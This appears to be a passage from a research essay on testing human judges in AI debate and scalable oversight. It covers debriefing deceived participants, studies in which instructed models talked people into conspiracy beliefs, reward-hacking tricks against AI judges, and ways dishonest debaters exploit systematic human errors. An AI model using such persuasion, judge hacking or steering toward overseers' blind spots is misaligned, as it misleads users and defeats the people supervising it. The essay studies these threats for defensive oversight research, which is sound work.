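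The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not tell how much the button contributed. Greenspan and Loftus corrected most of the errors about the camera without such a button, which suggests that the specific correction accounts for most of the effect.

### Whether an acknowledgement shows belief

The text beside the button in Clayton and colleagues' experiments began with "I affirm that I know I was exposed to false information" and then repeated the main point of the fact-check. For people who had read about the origins of the pandemic, this was "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab."

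A person who then rates the laboratory story as false may have changed their mind, copied the answer they had just read, or felt awkward about contradicting a statement they had just affirmed. All of these produce the same rating, so the large improvement may partly reflect compliance. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether people sincerely changed their beliefs and whether the change lasts.

Even a sincere answer given a minute after the correction doesn't show that the judge will remember the correction next month or has given up related beliefs, such as those about the gardener's debts.

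The researchers in the example study could test the button by giving every judge the same rebuttals and asking only a random half to acknowledge them. A week later, they could offer a small payment for correct answers to questions worded differently from the acknowledgement. If the button improved answers on the day but not a week later, it probably produced compliance. However, the test could detect only a large benefit. If 80% of judges returned, each half would include about 73 of the false answers, and the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about 13 percentage points.

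If judges must click a statement to finish the debriefing, it should be one that a judge who remains unconvinced can honestly accept. "I understand that the adviser had orders to defend a wrong answer" meets this standard because it is a fact about the study. "I affirm that the gardener is innocent" would force an unconvinced judge to lie. Judges should also have a box in which to disagree, since the researchers may have made a mistake.

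### Correction by a second AI

An AI adviser generates its arguments during the conversation, so researchers can't write every rebuttal beforehand. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* describes four experiments, with 3,996 people in total, in which another AI wrote the rebuttals.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The AI argued for the theory with about half of them, and their belief in it rose by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale. These people then read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next, they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o. The researchers gave it the full transcript and the misleading AI's instructions, and told it to identify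 and rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers again used the older GPT-4o for the corrections, and it reversed the effect of stronger persuaders. Claude Opus 4.6 had raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions. A corrector may not need to be as persuasive as the attacker if it has the attacker's instructions and can point to the facts.

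But everyone who had talked to a misleading AI received both the written warning and the second conversation, so the experiments can't show how much the conversation added. Participants also gave their last rating within minutes of confirming that they had probably seen false claims, which raises the same doubt about compliance as the button did.

If the theory is false, it is a bonus when belief in it ends below the starting level. In a judge experiment, though, a correction that simply makes people more sceptical could also make them reject true claims. The fourth experiment offers some reassurance, because the researchers also gave the corrective conversation to people whose first AI had argued against the theory, and it did not undo what they had learned. The example study should likewise debrief judges about their honest advisers, so that they don't discard good advice along with the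 bad.

#### Other beliefs and trust in AI

The misleading conversations also increased belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed. Being misled did little or nothing to lower people's trust in AI. In the first experiment, trust rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after misleading conversations and by 0.37 after accurate ones. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, trust was slightly higher after the accurate ones.

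The researchers measured these effects before the correction but not after it, so it is unclear whether the correction reversed them. Participants may have gone home with the right view of their chosen theory but with more belief in other theories and more trust in a system that had deceived them.

The evidence that AI corrections can last is better for cases where no AI misled people first. According to MIT Sloan, earlier research found that conversations with an AI reduced existing conspiracy beliefs for at least two months. However, a belief that someone has held for years may behave differently from one they have just acquired.

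#### When every claim is true

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by about 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 points for the same model without this restriction. In about 15% of the restricted conversations, the AI failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief 64% as much as usual by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

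A debriefing that only lists false claims may have nothing to list if the attacker misled the judge with true ones. Suppose an adviser truthfully tells a judge that the gardener was standing beside the open safe, but omits that the owner had asked for help moving it. The debriefing has to supply the missing fact and explain why it doesn't follow that the gardener was stealing. Restricting the attacker to true claims doesn't remove the need for debriefing. Even in the first two experiments, where the AI was free to invent evidence, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

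### Follow-ups after days, a week and six months

In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up readers of an Irish news website who had taken part in a study of fake news about COVID-19. Each person had read four true stories and two of four invented ones. One invented story linked coffee to milder symptoms, and another claimed that the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing personal data. Straight after the study, the researchers showed participants their two fake stories again, explained that they had made them up, and gave the true information.

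A week later, participants reported false memories of the fake stories 7.25% of the time, down from 12% originally. A false memory meant remembering the events from somewhere other than the study. Participants' average rating of how true the stories were fell from 29 to 21 out of 100. The corrected stories also no longer increased people's intention to act on them, for example by drinking more coffee.

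The drop from 12% to 7.25% slightly overstates the effect of the debriefing, because the follow-up included all four fake stories and each participant was seeing two of them for the first time. For the stories that the researchers had corrected, the rate of false memories averaged about 9%. But people rated these stories as less true than the new ones, so many people probably remembered a corrected story without believing it.

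The story about the app was much harder to correct. At the end of the follow-up, 22% of participants said they still believed it, even after reading that the researchers had invented it. The story was more plausible than the others, and people may have had their own reasons to distrust the app. A misleading adviser would naturally look for claims like this.

The researchers were unwilling to leave anyone misinformed during the pandemic, so they debriefed every participant and had no control group. Some of the improvement may have come from forgetting, or from participants knowing that a second survey by the same team might contain more fake stories.

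Most of the original participants also did not answer the follow-up. Of the 4,228 who completed the original study, 2,282 gave a valid email address and 1,738 responded. The researchers excluded 191 of these, mainly for inattention or looking up answers, leaving 1,547, or 37% of the original group. People who resented being fooled may have been less likely to leave an address.

Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Fool me twice*, contacted 630 people six months after a study with fabricated political news. According to Greene and Murphy, these people were less likely than newcomers to report a false memory of a story they had seen before, or to form one of a new fake story. Specific debriefings can apparently protect people for a long time, though a test after six months can't show what they believed in the first few weeks.

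In the false-memory study by Greene and colleagues, the immediate result was a good guide to the next few days. Just after the debriefing, 6.8% of participants still believed that they had once got lost in a shopping centre, and three days later 8% did. This debriefing was unusually careful. The interviewer asked each participant to guess which childhood event was false, revealed the answer, and explained that the researchers, not the participant's relative, had made it up. The interviewer did this slowly over a video call, and a debriefing on a web page may not work as well.

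In that study, people with false beliefs replied to the follow-up about as often as other participants, which is reassuring. But Greene and colleagues note that those most upset by the deception may not have replied.

In the example study, a lower return rate would leave the researchers less certain how many false answers persist. Suppose a specific debriefing works as well as the one that named the camera, and 18% of the returning judges repeat their false answer. If judges return at the 80% rate assumed earlier, the researchers will recheck about 146 of the 183 false answers and find about 26 that persist. They won't know whether the other 37 persist, so the true total could be from 26 to 63. If only 41% return, as in the fake-news study, they will recheck about 75 answers and find about 14 that persist, and the total could be from 14 to 122.

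### A procedure for the example study

These results suggest the following procedure. If it takes five extra minutes per judge at £12 an hour, the researchers will pay their 300 judges about £300 more in total.

1. Write the basic corrections before recruiting anyone. Each story needs the right answer, the passage that proves it, and an explanation of the clues that seem to point elsewhere. Someone who did not write the question should check all of these. If an answer is only probable, the correction should say so.

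2. Decide when to correct each claim. If judges learn after every session whether their adviser lied, they may become better at spotting lies, which would change the later results. With detective stories, the researchers can wait until the fourth verdict. Miketta's review gives some support for this, since a short delay made no difference in one experiment. The researchers should correct a medical claim before the next question, even if this complicates the analysis.

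3. Tell judges what happened and why. The page might read: "In your second and third sessions, we ordered the adviser to defend a wrong answer. We wanted to find out how often people can detect this." It should also identify the honest sessions. If many careful people made the same mistakes in the pilot, the researchers can truthfully say so, which may make judges feel less foolish.

4. Rebut what each judge actually heard. A second AI can compare the transcript with the story, then list the adviser's inventions and misleading omissions beside the passages that answer them. The researchers should first compare its lists with their own on pilot transcripts, because a corrector that makes up evidence would create new false beliefs. They should also read the real transcripts after the study and write to any judge whose correction missed something important.

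5. Check that judges have understood. Like Google DeepMind's compulsory quiz, the check should come before judges leave. It could ask who committed the crime, which of several claims the adviser invented, and something that depends on one of those claims, such as whether the gardener needed money. After a wrong answer, the page can show the relevant passage and ask once more. The result should not affect anyone's pay, and it shows only that the judge has understood the correction, not that they will go on believing it.

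6. Ask again for permission to use the data. Greene and Murphy did this immediately after their debriefing. Greene and colleagues offered withdrawal both after the interview and in the follow-up survey, and nobody accepted. Judges should know that they will receive full pay either way. The researchers have to keep a link between names and answers until the last follow-up, and can then delete it.

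7. Reach people who leave early. The button for stopping should lead to the debriefing instead of closing the study. Some people will simply shut the browser, so the consent form should ask permission to send them one message afterwards. Within an hour or so, the researchers can automatically send corrections for every session the person started, including unfinished ones. They should report how many of these messages went unopened and count those people as uncorrected.

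8. Recheck beliefs after a week or a month, using the follow-up tests already planned. Each test should end with the right answers, and anyone who still gives the adviser's answer should get the full rebuttal again and the name of someone to contact. The researchers should try this on pilot judges first. If those judges remain wrong more often about stories they discussed with a misleading adviser than about the others, the researchers should rewrite the debriefing before they recruit anyone else.

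## What the ethical limits leave untested

The example study protects its judges partly by keeping the strongest attacks away from them. It bans threats, appeals to guilt and the use of sensitive personal data, and its questions concern crimes that never happened. So even if the judges do well in a carefully run experiment, an AI company can't conclude from this that people can safely supervise a persuasive AI system.

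### What failures and passes prove

Let A be the set of all attacks that a capable AI system could use on a judge, and let e(a) be the probability that the judge gives a wrong verdict when facing attack a. The permitted attacks, P, are a subset of A, and the attacks that researchers actually try, T, are a subset of P. A larger set can't have a smaller maximum, so:

highest e(a) in T ≤ highest e(a) in P ≤ highest e(a) in A

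If one argument in the example study fools judges 40% of the time, the worst-case error is at least 40%, whatever the researchers left out. If the most successful argument fools them 2% of the time, the worst case could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, because an argument the researchers left out might fool them more often. A low error rate in the study therefore doesn't establish safety.

This reasoning assumes that the judges and their situation stay the same. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which describes the Google DeepMind experiments, reports significant differences between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A failure among British online workers therefore suggests only that engineers in Bangalore might fail too. The reasoning also assumes that the attack is possible in real use. An adviser that misquotes a story the judge can't see would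 be much less able to mislead a judge who could open the text.

Banning an attack can lower the worst error that researchers find, but it can't raise it. Limits that change the judges or their situation can raise or lower the measured error.

### Which way each limit biases the result

Low stakes probably make the measured error too high. A judge in the example study loses £2 for getting a detective story wrong, while someone who approves software for a power station has far more reason to check it. The bias may be small, since a $15 bonus did not stop the freelancers hired by Recchia and colleagues from growing more confident in wrong answers. High stakes can also bring stress and long hours, which cause mistakes.

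Leaving out long relationships probably makes the measured error too low. The adviser in the example study has a few minutes to win a judge's trust, while an assistant at work could be reliable for a year and then mislead its user once, when it matters. Familiarity might also help the user notice that something has changed, but there is little experimental evidence either way. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people used a chatbot to answer factual questions. People took an average of 5.6 turns in conversations that ended in a wrong answer and 4.5 in those that ended in a right one. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking for longer caused the mistakes.

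An adviser that knows a judge's medical history or private messages has more attacks to choose from, so withholding this information can only lower the worst error found in a test, though it is unclear by how much. The Google DeepMind researchers cite one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, the tailored AI was barely more persuasive than the generic one. But a guess at someone's age and politics is much less useful to an attacker than a secret that person badly wants to keep.

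Excluding vulnerable people from a study may barely change the average error while hiding the worst case. Suppose 2% of a company's raters are going through a crisis, such as a bereavement, and an attacker fools them 90% of the time, compared with 40% for everyone else. The average for all raters is 41%, only one point higher than the 40% that a study without the vulnerable raters would find. But an attacker that can choose a rater in crisis, or wait until a rater is in one, will succeed 90% of the time.

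Because severe emotional pressure is banned, the tests also underestimate the worst error judges could make, by an unknown amount. In the Google DeepMind experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, but those appeals were mild and are a poor guide to the effect of a credible threat against someone's family. A threatened judge may also know the right answer but report the wrong one out of fear, an error that a test of people's ability to spot bad arguments would never reveal.

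Judges who know that an adviser may have been told to mislead them are on their guard, so they probably make fewer errors in misleading sessions than unsuspecting users would. The even split between honest and misleading advisers adds to this bias, because people who audit AI systems at work may see nothing wrong for weeks. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda warns that attention is hard to sustain when failures are rare.

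Unsuspecting users may also stop checking. Recchia and colleagues suspect from their reanalysis that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. Someone who defers to an assistant that is right 99% of the time will do very well on average but miss all of its mistakes.

Most of these biases lower the error rate measured in misleading sessions, so that rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

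### What it costs to search, and to find nothing

Even within the ethical limits, finding the strongest attack means trying many. If an AI system writes 500 candidate arguments and researchers try each one on 20 judges, people will be exposed to misleading arguments 10,000 times, almost 17 times as often as in the example study. If each judge had two misleading and two honest sessions, the search would need 5,000 judges, who would cost about £91,000 at the rate Recchia and colleagues paid. If judges reached the wrong verdict in 40% of the misleading sessions, the search would cause 4,000 wrong verdicts.

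Twenty judges per argument are also too few to identify the best argument. Suppose all 500 arguments are equally good and fool judges 40% of the time. There is still a better than even chance that at least one will fool 15 or more of its 20 judges. The researchers might then report a worst-case error of 75% that was due only to luck. To avoid this, they could retest the ten most successful arguments on 100 new judges each, which would add 1,000 exposures.

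Searching through many arguments is far cheaper with AI judges than with human ones. For Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, researchers had an AI model write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per problem. An AI judge scored the results for about $3. If people had instead spent five minutes judging each of the 50,000 complete exchanges at £12 an hour, the judging would have cost £50,000 per problem.

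A search that finds no errors is also hard to interpret. Suppose judges make no errors in the 600 misleading sessions of the example study. If their true error rate is p and the sessions are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^600. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate.

The bound is much weaker if errors depend on who the judge is or which story they discuss. About 281 of the 300 judges meet at least one misleading adviser. Suppose the researchers use eight stories, drawn at random from all those they might have used.

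| What determines whether an attack works | Number tested without a failure | 95% upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in each session | 600 sessions | 0.5% |
| The judge | 281 judges | 1.1% |
| The story | 8 stories | 31% |

In the last case, even if a method reliably fooled judges on almost a third of stories, the study would still have a 5% chance of missing it. The researchers would need more stories to reduce that chance, since adding judges would not help.

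All three bounds apply only to the kinds of attack the researchers sampled. Even the 0.5% bound offers limited reassurance, because a real attacker doesn't have to pick its arguments at random. Suppose 1 in 200 of the adviser's arguments would fool any judge. An AI system that drafts 500 arguments has a 92% chance of writing at least one of these, and if it can recognise that argument, it can use it every time.

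### Why rare errors matter to debate

In theoretical versions of debate, the debaters divide a large claim into smaller ones, and a person answers only a few simple questions at the end instead of checking the whole argument. This saves a great deal of human effort, but it gives the debaters some control over which questions people answer.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 UK AISI post by Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Asking again usually corrects random errors. Systematic errors are more dangerous because people give the same wrong answer each time, and debaters who learn to steer towards those questions can win with false claims.

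Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit the beliefs and biases of the people judging them. They describe a 2026 paper on the subject in which Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, the three also argue that it is crucial to know how judges perform in the worst case, across all the claims an adversary can reach.

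In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues report that models trained to please an AI judge learned tricks such as impersonation and comments like "The judge is convinced". Arcadia Alignment found that on coding problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the AI win more often but lowered the share of correct solutions. People would probably see through some of these tricks, but they have weaknesses of their own, and a system that tries enough arguments can find those weaknesses even if it doesn't understand why the arguments work.

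### Learning more within the limits

Researchers can repeat an attack on several harmless subjects, such as detective stories, popular misconceptions about history and the instructions for an invented machine. If it works equally well on all of them, it is more likely to work on medical or security questions too. In the Google DeepMind experiments, however, results for money, health and public policy did not predict one another well. An attack that fools people about a detective story may also fool them about drug doses, but people who resist it in the story might still be fooled in a conversation about their medicine.

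Some adults can also reasonably agree to attacks that would be unacceptable to use on ordinary online participants. Professional negotiators, security testers or experienced debaters could consent to several weeks of flattery and pressure from an adviser they know to be hostile, and choose which personal facts it may use. These volunteers would probably be harder to fool than most people, so an attack that worked on them would be alarming, but one that failed might still work on others.

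People who expect dishonest arguments have already helped to expose serious weaknesses in debate. *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's early debate experiments, thanks contractors who took part. According to UK AISI's agenda, OpenAI's human studies showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. To deal with ambiguity, the researchers proposed a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent. That copy has not seen the later debate, so it can't adjust the meaning of its words to suit. The contractors knew they were in a debate, so the researchers could discover these problems without hiding the possibility of dishonesty from them.

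#### Small steps and stopping rules

For stronger attacks, researchers can begin with 20 volunteers and a mild version, check on them the next day, and increase the pressure only if they are well. Suppose the study stops if at least two volunteers are still upset. If the attack upsets 15% of people for that long, the study will stop 82% of the time. If it upsets 5%, the study will stop about one time in four. This rule protects volunteers from attacks that upset many people but not from ones that badly harm a few, so a single severe reaction should also be enough to stop the study.

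Stopping rules can also spare people unnecessary misleading sessions. If judges go wrong in 20 of the first 50 such sessions, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 26% to 55%. If a company needs a rate below 5%, that result is enough to show the judges' rate is too high, and the researchers can cancel the other 550 misleading sessions. Before the study begins, they should decide when to check the results, because checking after every session makes a false alarm more likely.

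Showing that a judge is unreliable takes far fewer sessions than showing that a judge is safe. Fifty can be enough to show unreliability, while even 600 sessions without a failure leave a lot of doubt about safety.

#### Screening arguments on AI judges

If AI judges reduce 500 candidate arguments to ten, and 100 people then judge each of those, the number of human exposures falls from 50,000 to 1,000. This screening works only if the arguments that fool AI judges also fool people. A false announcement that the judge is already convinced may work on a language model but look absurd to a person. The screening would also discard an appeal to loneliness that might persuade people but fails on a language model.

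Researchers can check whether the AI judges' screening works by also testing ten arguments picked at random from those the judges rejected. With 50 people per argument, testing both sets takes only 1,000 exposures. If people fall for the rejected arguments as often as the selected ones, the screening has failed to pick out the more deceptive arguments, and a low error rate for the selected arguments is no evidence that the search was thorough.

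### Protocols that tolerate mistakes

Developers can also design debates in which some human errors don't matter. In the version Hilton and Irving propose, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob chooses a rule that covers at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ, and he can replace the human answers to those questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if her case would survive human errors on any set of questions that small.

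Bob's rule could be far too complicated to write down, so Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. They also suggest asking about a random sample of questions from μ to make sure that Cliff does not overrule people too often.

Commenting on the post, Wei Dai doubted that this would leave Alice much chance on narrow questions. Only a tiny fraction of the answers people might give bear on any one detective story. If Bob can choose his rule after hearing which story it is, he may be able to overrule every relevant answer, and Alice will lose even when she is right. Dai's own example, from computing, raises the same difficulty.

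Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Alternatively, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it sets the margin for error by what is practical rather than what is safe.

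Experiments with judges could supply some of the missing evidence. Hilton and Irving point out that developers can look at trained debaters' debates to see which questions they put to people. Researchers could collect harmless examples of these questions, mix them with ordinary ones and give them to informed judges. If judges were wrong on 2% of the ordinary questions and 30% of the debaters' questions, the debaters would have found a systematic weakness.

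#### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for this. If each of K judges is wrong with probability q, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to:

q(1 − q)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

For a single judge who is wrong 40% of the time, this is 0.24. For seven such judges with independent errors, it falls to about 0.034. If they all make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and the value stays at 0.24, so the other six judges add nothing. In the experiment, the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

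Groups of people may gain more from debate. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. But their debaters did not search for a bias that all the judges shared.

Liu and colleagues used arguments designed to exploit common biases. Judges of these debates explained their verdicts in 196 cases, and they sided with the manipulative debater in 62% of them. No type of reasoning protected them, including reliance on physical evidence. The members of a panel of such judges would probably make many of the same errors.

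Another option is to accept only confident verdicts. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when they kept only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, but this left 27.6% of the verdicts. An attacker could learn to make judges confident in wrong answers. The single advisers in the same study already raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

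#### Adding an opponent

Experiments with automated judges suggest that an opponent can make up for some of a judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that, with a rebuttal added, training with a weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic reduced judge hacking on coding problems and formal proofs, although a further rebuttal lowered accuracy on the proofs.

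In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, accuracy with a single adviser fell as the adviser became more capable, as long as the judge did not learn. Accuracy in debates stayed about the same. Debate was barely more accurate than combining the same judge's answers over randomly masked images, so the opponent may have helped mainly by making the judge harder to exploit rather than by exposing the truth.

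### Whether ethics is the main obstacle

Ethics is the main obstacle if researchers would learn more from forbidden attacks than from better attackers, larger budgets or more realistic tasks.

Ethics arguably already limits these tests more than money or a shortage of skilled attackers does. A large AI company could easily afford £91,000 to try 500 arguments on people. Skilled attackers are also easier to find than when researchers had to hire university debaters. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) reports that AI systems now outdo even expert debaters. But whatever their budget, researchers cannot ethically threaten judges, or befriend a lonely person for a year in order to betray them. A hostile AI system would not be bound by these limits, and such attacks might work best.

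The counterargument is that researchers have barely explored the attacks they are allowed to use. Liu and colleagues tried four scripted tactics, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study defended fixed statements. Persuading voters is also a different skill from finding the one argument that makes a careful judge misread the evidence.

Bowman describes a way to train for that skill. A judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives the debater defending A a small reward and the other debater a small penalty, so both learn to do whatever sways the judge. Training this way would probably take an enormous number of human verdicts. Researchers could ethically do it with detective stories and informed judges, so the obstacles are the expense and the patience required.

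Some obstacles to realistic tests have nothing to do with ethics. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the answers. Researchers can study much of this with harmless tasks. The lack of expertise is the hardest to reproduce, and permission to frighten judges would not help, because an experiment needs questions with known answers, while future supervisors may face questions that no person can answer.

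Attacker skill, money and realism still limit most experiments on human judges more than ethics does, but ethics is already the main obstacle to studying threats, long manipulative relationships and the use of intimate secrets.

In other settings, researchers can watch for the point at which ethics becomes the main obstacle by retesting the best permitted argument on new judges as they search harder, and recording how often the judges err. If the error rate rises from 40% to 60% when the search grows from 500 candidate arguments to 5,000, researchers still have plenty to learn from permitted attacks. If it stays at 40% even with a much better attacker, the forbidden attacks have become the larger unknown.
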